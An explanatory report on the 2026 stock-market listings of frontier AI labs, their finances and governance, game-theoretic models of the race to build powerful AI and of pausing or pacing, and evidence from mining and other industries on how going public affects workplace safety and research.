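# Competition, stock-market listings and calls to slow down at frontier AI labs

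## The companies, the money and what going public involves

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. In 2026 several of these companies competed to release stronger models and to raise money on the stock market, while some of their leaders and employees asked for development to slow down. These goals conflict, because a company that has promised investors fast growth may find it costly to hold back a product for safety reasons. A listed company also has to tell the public far more about its risks than a private one does. How strong each effect is depends on what the labs owe, what the law requires of them, and which kind of slowdown they have in mind.

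### The companies and their listings

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Both companies earn their money mainly by selling AI models. Other frontier labs are part of larger businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains models alongside its advertising business. In China, the e-commerce group Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and its smaller rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax.

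In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Of the two American companies that do little besides AI, Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has only sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI filed its draft S-1. Primack (2026) wrote in Axios's *Anthropic files for its IPO* that Anthropic filed its draft in early June, "just weeks after" OpenAI, which would put OpenAI's filing in May. He linked to an article of 20 May, but on that day OpenAI was still preparing to file, perhaps by the Friday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026). The May date therefore seems to come from a report of a plan. OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June in *Confidential submission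 of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), saying only that it had "recently submitted" the draft. It may have done so in late May, but the only firm date is that of the announcement. Anthropic had announced its own draft a week earlier, on 1 June, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

Filings and listings as of 5 December 2026:

| Company | Filing | First trading | Raised |
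|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (as Google) | April 2004 | August 2004, Nasdaq | $1.7bn |
| Meta (as Facebook) | February 2012 | May 2012, Nasdaq | $16bn |
| Alibaba | May 2014 | September 2014, New York | $25bn |
| Zhipu | December 2025 | January 2026, Hong Kong | about $0.6bn |
| MiniMax | December 2025 | January 2026, Hong Kong | about $0.6bn |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Public prospectus in late May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | nearly $86bn |
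| Anthropic | Draft announced 1 June 2026; public prospectus 26 October | 19 November 2026, Nasdaq | $93.5bn |
| OpenAI | Draft announced 8 June 2026; no public prospectus | None; expected in the first half of 2027 | – |

### Why the labs need outside money

OpenAI took in $13.07bn in 2025 and spent $34bn, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified. Research and development alone cost $19.18bn, more than OpenAI's revenue, and the operating loss (the loss from running the business) was $20.92bn. Press coverage often gives a larger net loss of $38.5bn. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company that year, which changed the book value of investors' convertible interests and warrants. This accounting loss used no cash, so the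 operating loss is a better guide to how much money OpenAI needs.

OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since then. Revenue rose from $6.7bn in the second quarter of 2026 to $10bn in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Over the same period, its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, grew from $10.1bn to $10.9bn. Including the cost of shares given to staff, OpenAI's third-quarter loss was about $13.5bn, against $567m at Anthropic, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

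Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and $40bn in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It also expects revenue to triple in 2027, from $35bn to about $105bn. If revenue instead stayed all year at $50bn, the annual rate OpenAI told investors it had reached by September 2026, it would fall $55bn short of the forecast. That shortfall is larger than the entire cash burn planned for the year. Some costs would fall too, since serving fewer sales takes fewer computers. Even so, the plan has little room for a year without growth, whatever the reason.

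The longer-term plans are larger still. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600bn for computing by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) put the projection at $750bn by July, and a company presentation from the same month gave $856bn. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cautioned that the presentation covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. The presentation also forecast $278bn of cash burn from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305bn forecast in May. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because OpenAI's partners pay for much of the construction and rely on its later payments to recover their money. OpenAI can lower a target but not what it owes under a signed contract, and it has published no accounts that would show how much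 of the total it is bound to pay.

So far private investors have covered the gap. In February OpenAI announced $110bn of new investment, including $50bn from Amazon and $30bn each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In September it set out to raise a further $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. It then cut the target to at most $20bn at $1.25tn, and had still not closed the deal at the start of December (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Borrowing is expensive for a company with no credit rating from the major agencies. A stock-market listing could raise more. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made that case in April, when she told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

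The large technology companies are the labs' backers, suppliers and competitors at the same time. Of the $34bn that OpenAI spent in 2025, $17.2bn went to Microsoft, mostly for computing. These companies also spend more than a lab with no other business could fund from its own sales. When they announced results at the start of 2026, Amazon said it planned about $200bn of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175bn to $185bn, and Meta $115bn to $135bn. Profits from advertising and cloud services pay for most of this, but not always all of it. In June, Google was planning to raise $80bn for its AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

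### How a US listing works

A company begins by sending the SEC a draft prospectus on Form S-1, which contains its accounts, a description of its governance and a long list of risks. SEC staff review the draft in private and send back comments, and the company revises it. At this stage it can still withdraw without publicity, and both Anthropic and OpenAI described their filings as an option to go public. But under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the company must publish the prospectus and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The SEC kept that rule for listings when it relaxed others in March 2025, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025) explained.

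The company then holds a roadshow, in which its executives and the banks managing the sale (the underwriters) visit large funds, which tell the banks how many shares they would buy and at what price. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, so it could begin its roadshow on 10 November at the earliest. The company and its banks set the price on the evening before trading begins. Anthropic chose $83 a share on 18 November, above its announced range, valuing the company at $1.5tn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, and trading opened the next day.

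Reports of the money raised in Anthropic's IPO often give two figures, $81.3bn and $93.5bn. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave the lower one, which covers the 980 million shares in the basic offer. The higher one includes another 147 million shares that Anthropic's banks bought by using in full the option underwriters usually hold to buy more shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) announced that about $91.6bn of the $93.5bn went to the company. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock.

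Most employees and early investors cannot sell their shares on the first day of trading because they have signed lock-up agreements with the underwriters. These agreements commonly last about 180 days, though some companies release the shares in stages. They are private contracts, so their terms vary between listings.

From then on the company files public reports on a fixed schedule, one annual and three quarterly each year. Large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file the quarterly report, according to the legal news service Mondaq. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. Supporters of such a change have long hoped it would reduce companies' focus on short-term results. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when four accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors,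 and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

### Directors, votes and public benefit corporations

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law sets their directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary corporation must act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom overrule a decision that directors made honestly and on good information. The board of such a corporation could therefore delay a dangerous model and defend the delay as protecting the company's long-term value. The delay would be harder to defend if the board admitted to giving up shareholders' money purely to benefit outsiders.

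A public benefit corporation has more freedom here. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Axios reported that Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

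In practice, the status allows a board to pursue the public purpose more than it forces the board to do so. The law does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Only shareholders can sue a board for neglecting the purpose, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of its public purpose. The price in November was above the announced range, which gives no sign of a heavy discount, although nobody can know what the company would have fetched as an ordinary corporation.

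Shareholders' votes matter as much as directors' duties, because shareholders elect the directors. Many technology companies issue several classes of share with different voting power. At Alphabet and Meta the founders hold shares with ten votes each, so outside investors can rarely force the company to move faster or more carefully. Small shareholders have also been able to put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and activists have used these to ask technology companies for reports on AI risks. In September 2026 the SEC moved to scrap the rules on these proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*).

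### How a listing could change safety decisions

Payment commitments affect how long a lab tests a model, whether it releases the model, and how much computing it sets aside for safety research. A lab that has contracted for data centres owes the money whether or not its next model has passed its tests, so a delay postpones income without reducing the bills. Selling shares eases this pressure because the company does not have to repay shareholders by a set date, as it does lenders. Anthropic's $91.6bn could give it more time for testing. It could also serve as the basis for still larger computing contracts, in which case the pressure would return and be greater.

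Freedman points out in *Anthropic files for IPO* that a listing could let Anthropic's employees turn their stock into cash. Until the lock-up ends and they can sell, an engineer who publicly criticises a release may be reducing the value of their own savings. Once they have sold, they can afford to object or resign.

A listing would make the pressure OpenAI already faces from investors more public and more frequent. Analysts forecast a listed company's results each quarter, and its share price can fall within minutes if a product is late. These earnings expectations are the source of pressure people mention most, but it is easy to exaggerate what a listing adds, because private investors watch results too. OpenAI's executives took its investors through the third-quarter figures on a call in November, and Friar had already described the company in April as "acting with the good hygiene of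 a public company".

Going public has a clearer effect on disclosure. Outsiders know about OpenAI's finances largely from leaked documents and unnamed sources, whereas Anthropic's results are now in a filing for which it can be held liable in court. A prospectus must also cover risks and incidents that are "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would think them important. Because that test is about money, a dangerous result in an internal experiment might matter a great deal to the public and still not count as material.

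Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false or misleading statement in the prospectus, and the company is liable even if it made the mistake innocently. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A lab that tells investors it tests every model before release therefore has a new reason to do so, but its lawyers also have a reason to replace that promise with a vaguer one.

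### What "slowing down" can mean

People who ask the labs to slow down are often asking for different things. Slowing deployment means finishing a model and then releasing it later, or to fewer users. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Mythos model, which it withheld from wide release but shared with partners so they could find and fix security flaws. Training continues in the meantime, and the lab's staff can use the unreleased model, including to build its successor.

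Slowing development means raising the capability of new models more slowly, whether or not the company releases them. Pacing means doing this deliberately, with a lab or several labs together continuing to train models but limiting the rate of improvement so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops training above some level for a period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A ban is a legal prohibition, with either no end date or conditions for lifting it. The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

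Holding back a finished model delays income after the lab has already paid for the training. Pausing training saves some of the training cost, and the lab still earns money from models already on sale, but it must keep paying for its data-centre contracts and may lose customers to a rival that has not paused.

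## Why a company finds it hard to slow down alone

A lab that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower chance of disaster. In some formal models of this problem, racing is rational however bad the outcome could be, while in others labs would slow down out of self-interest. The results differ mainly because the assumed level of risk varies and because labs can see what their rivals are doing in only some of the models.

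### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

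A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds the rival winning safely. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the follower is behind by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D, and its expected payoff from winning that way is about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

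s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses full safety if its lead, D, is at least as large as e. Otherwise it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, because any more caution would make overtaking worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05. A 5% chance of winning safely is worth the same to the follower as a 25% chance of the leader winning safely, because it values its own safe win at 1 and the leader's at 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.5, though neither team has become more skilled or found better precautions.

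Anything that makes a rival's success more damaging to a lab has the same effect as enmity. A lab with large fixed costs loses more by coming second than one that could cover its costs from current sales. OpenAI's plan for 2027 depends on revenue tripling, so a rival's success could hurt it badly even if the executives on both sides got along.

The model also has a surprising result about information. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random value between 0 and 0.5.

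| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that can see a close rival cut corners to stay ahead of it, and a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. But when enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot of speed, as in the table, it is safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. The paper's abstract is therefore too simple when it says that danger rises the more teams know.

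Having more teams in a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a different game, the stag hunt, each side would rather slow down if it were sure the other would too. The name comes from hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

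*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that which game the labs are playing depends on the level of risk. In its model, slowing means not building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains some amount and its rival loses the same amount. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer a disaster. The table below shows one lab's expected payoff when winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90.

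| This lab | Its rival | 5% risk of disaster (prisoner's dilemma) | 20% risk of disaster (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Slows | +5 | −10 |
| Slows | Races | −14 | −26 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5% risk, the lab does better by racing whether or not its rival slows down, so even perfect proof that the rival has slowed would not give it a reason to do the same. At this level of risk, verification helps only if cheating has consequences, such as a penalty worth more than 5 or a rival that starts racing again when it detects cheating.

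At 20% risk, a lab prefers to slow down if it is confident enough that its rival will too, so verification may be enough by itself. With these numbers, the lab has to think its rival is at least 44% likely to slow. That threshold is much higher near the boundary between the two games, at about 90% when the risk is 11%.

That boundary is at 10% because the disaster here is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, a 1% risk would be enough to make the race a stag hunt. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement should be possible by the lab leaders' own estimates. But both sides have to put the risk that high. A lab that puts it at 5% will race whatever its rival does, and a more worried rival that knows this will race too. One reader objected that leaders may value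 winning far more than the essay assumes, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much bleaker model, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. The last two rows of the table help explain why. At 20% risk, a lab facing a determined rival expects to lose 18 to disaster whether or not it races, so its choice depends only on the further 8 it would lose by letting the rival win. This reasoning is sound if someone will build the system anyway, and no more safely without competition, but it does not apply if the lab's restraint would cause its rival to hold back.

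At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that the labs would slow down if their rivals did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

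### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, meaning that each company thinks the others will probably cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs, and each corresponds to a row of the table above:

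- Both companies gain a lot if both are careful.
- A careless company gains little from a careful rival.
- A careful company loses little if its rival turns out to be careless.
- Both lose a lot if both are careless.

A close race damages several of these at once, because a small betrayal can then decide who leads. In 2018, OpenAI tried to reduce that danger by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI means AI as capable as people across most tasks. Askell and colleagues also pointed out that treating the race as a single-round game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating.

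Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a continuing race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

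The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain a slow pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms prefer pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but an unconditional race is not.

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a rate of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up once the rival has caught up. It earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, so slowing alone is a mistake. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

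Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because labs can develop and use models internally before anyone outside knows. If a firm hides its cheating for six months in this example, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if rivals find out about cheating quickly. Evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

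Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each fears that its rival may be one that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never, and better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

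Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps, but they consider different information. A lab has more reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, and less if it learns that its rival has slowed. An inspection could reveal both facts, so its effect depends on what the inspectors pass on.

People seem to react to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated game in which a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice a step and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. In later exploratory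 analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The game had no shared catastrophe, so it tests how people respond to competition more than how they weigh a common danger.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

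Anthropic's supporters have long hoped for a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts stricter safety practices and its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give this hope some theoretical support. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News).

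In the 2013 model, the effect of a commitment to more caution depends on its size. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 would normally choose a safety level of 0.25. If it commits to 0.3 instead, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.1, so the winner is more reckless than the leader would have been. If it commits to full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 20%. But the leader then loses the race and its own payoff drops from 0.25 to 0.16, which a board answerable to shareholders would find hard to defend.

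Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one lab slows a little, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But in a crowded field each rival also becomes a more serious contender, so an extra month counts for more, which is a reason to speed up. With two labs, any prize for leading is enough to make the rival slow down. With more labs, the prize must be large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway. It must be more than three times as large with three equal labs, and more than eight times as large with four.

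Gan also estimates how a common rule would affect the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule sets the same research share for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Restraint by one lab alone achieves much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to reproduce them, so the figures are not a forecast of a race. The gap between racing and a common rule is more useful, though its size depends on the same assumptions.

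Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps less in this model. If every lab must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the labs respond by putting more computing into capability research too.

A lab can lead by example without slowing much, by publishing its safety rules or test results. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But a lab's example can also lower standards. GovAI worried that rivals would treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Don't rely on a race to the top* makes the more basic objection that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. This matters because a single careless developer can cause a disaster if it wins the race.

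### How well the models fit the labs

Several companies can prosper at once in today's market. Investors have put huge sums into both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they evidently do not expect a single winner. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market among teams according to their speed, which is closer to the present situation than a single prize. Sharing the rewards weakens the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if arriving early is half as decisive, the 18 months become 29 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

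Labs also release new models often enough to respond to one another, as the repeated games assume. Both points would matter less if AI began to speed up its own development so much that the other labs could never catch the leader. The race would then have something like a final round, after which no one could punish a lab that had cheated. The case for racing is therefore strongest if its advocates are right about how fast AI will improve, but a mistake would also be hardest to correct in that case.

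Customers reward some kinds of safety. A business will not keep paying for a model that leaks its data or invents figures, and a lab that fixes such faults gains sales, so this work need not slow the lab down the way safety work does in the 2013 model. But as Askell and colleagues noted, buyers can rarely judge the hidden risks of a complex system, and many of the people it could harm are not customers.

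Liability has a similar limit. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls on the developer that cuts corners, as it roughly does when a data breach ends in a lawsuit. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster that hits every team equally, as a loss of control over a powerful AI might. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns. Anthropic has more to lose in court than a start-up, but even its whole market value could fall far short of the cost of a global catastrophe.

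Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, and they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures.

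## What going public has done to safety in other industries

Mining and manufacturing companies have moved on and off the stock market for decades, so their accident records can help test whether a listing makes a company less careful. The test is difficult because companies choose when to list. A mining company might sell shares just as it starts digging deeper, more dangerous seams, and its accident rate would then rise whether or not it had listed. Researchers have dealt with this problem by following the same workplace through a change of owner, or by studying companies that failed to list because of bad luck.

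### Coal mines under private and listed owners

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) covers 4,257 American coal mines owned by 1,411 parent companies, 68 of which were listed at some point. Some mines passed from private to public ownership when a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Their type of coal and natural ventilation stayed the same, so neither can explain a change in safety.

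After the change, safety violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by almost 57%, but the most dangerous violations did not increase. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, and safety worsened mainly in the mines with the largest gains in output. If wages and hours stayed fixed, the extra coal was worth about $3.2m a year to the average mine.

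Gilje and Wittry argue that a private owner who knows the mine can tell bad management from a bad coal price, while scattered shareholders cannot. When prices fall, the manager of a listed company therefore has more reason to push up output and hope nothing goes wrong. The effect appeared only in years of falling prices. It also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, which suggests that private owners had taken more care when they lived close to the miners. When the regulator moved its inspectors further away, listed companies' mines became more productive and broke more safety rules, but private companies' mines did not.

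The mines that changed hands were not chosen at random, so listed companies may have bought the ones they thought they could work more intensively. Gilje and Wittry did check that safety and output were not already changing before the sale. Deaths are rare at any one mine, so the fourfold rise in deaths is probably based on few cases and is less certain than the rise in violations. The abstract of Gilje and Wittry's 2022 revision reports the same finding but no longer calls the deterioration dramatic.

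The pattern also holds in reverse, with workplaces becoming safer when listed companies go private. In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 244 listed American companies that went private this way. It compared the change in injuries at their workplaces with the change at similar workplaces in the same industry, which removes any trend common to both. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the level before the buyout. Inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits, so the companies had not simply stopped reporting injuries.

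Injuries fell more at companies that many stock analysts had followed and at those whose big shareholders had traded often. This is consistent with short-term market pressure having caused injuries, but Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. The new owners wanted profit as much as any shareholder does. Companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a buyout firm to sell.

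### The pressure to meet a forecast

A company's share price can fall sharply when its earnings narrowly miss analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used these forecasts to identify companies under strain. A company that meets or barely beats its forecast is more likely to have strained to raise its profit than one that misses or easily beats it. Their sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecast. The extra injuries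 were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

This is a correlation, and a busy year could raise both profits and injuries without any pressure from analysts. But a busy year should also help some companies beat their forecasts easily, and companies that did so had fewer injuries. The link was weaker where managers had more reason to prevent injuries: in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records.

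Analysts may also make companies safer by watching them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls. Companies might benefit from this scrutiny in general and still cut corners when they are about to miss a target. It is harder to reconcile the benefit with the finding that injuries fell most after buyouts of the companies with the most analysts. The evidence that companies become less safe when they are about to miss a target is therefore stronger than the evidence that analyst coverage makes them less safe.

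### Putting safety records in front of investors

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause to that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The clause required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government had published the same records on a website since 2000, so the clause gave investors no new information, but it made the records much easier to notice.

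*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure law with 23,533 mines whose owners were not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the law, relative to the others. The safety improvements cost money, because coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

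Christensen and colleagues tested whether public anger about the disaster had affected large, well-known owners more than others. They looked at a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and the two groups reacted to it in the same way. Minor citations did not rise, so inspectors seem unlikely to have gone easier on listed companies by downgrading serious citations to minor ones, which the companies did not have to report.

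Part of the effect may have come through the share price. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner has to tell investors within four business days. Shares fell by an average of 0.41% around these announcements, and mutual funds, especially those that advertise socially responsible investment, reduced their holdings in the same quarters. Senior managers also had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, which may have made it harder for them to ignore.

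These results show that a disclosure rule made listed companies' mines safer than they would otherwise have been. They do not show that those mines were safer than private companies' mines, and Gilje and Wittry found that they were less safe. The rule was unusually strict, because companies had to report every serious violation, even those too small to matter to investors, and the figures came from government inspectors.

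### Research that pays off late

Much AI safety research leads to no product, or to none for years, so it matters whether listed companies lose interest in such work. The best-designed study on this question, Bernstein (2015), *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared the patents of technology companies that completed a listing with those of companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to go public, so they are more alike than listed and private companies in general. But a company might withdraw because its research was going badly, which would bias the comparison.

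Bernstein got around this by using movements of the NASDAQ share index in the two months after each filing. If the market drops in that period, a company is much more likely to call off its listing, however good its research is. Comparing companies that filed in the same year before a rise or a fall is therefore a little like comparing people assigned to different treatments by a coin toss. Economists call market movements used in this way an instrument. They would be a bad instrument if they affected research in some other way, but two-month movements at other times, when a company's ownership was already settled, had no relation to its later patents.

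In the five years after listing, the companies produced as many patents as before, but later inventors cited them about 40% less (about 50% in Bernstein's 2011 draft), which suggests the ideas were less original. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to Bernstein's *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017). Those who left often founded companies. The listed companies made up some of the loss by buying other firms, which supplied almost a third of their patents.

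Bernstein thinks the most likely reason is that managers choose safer projects when they have to explain themselves to the stock market. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. Larrain, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Strategy*, applied a similar method to companies in 16 European countries and found that listing made them more profitable. Both results would follow if listed companies put less effort into new ideas and more into selling what they already have.

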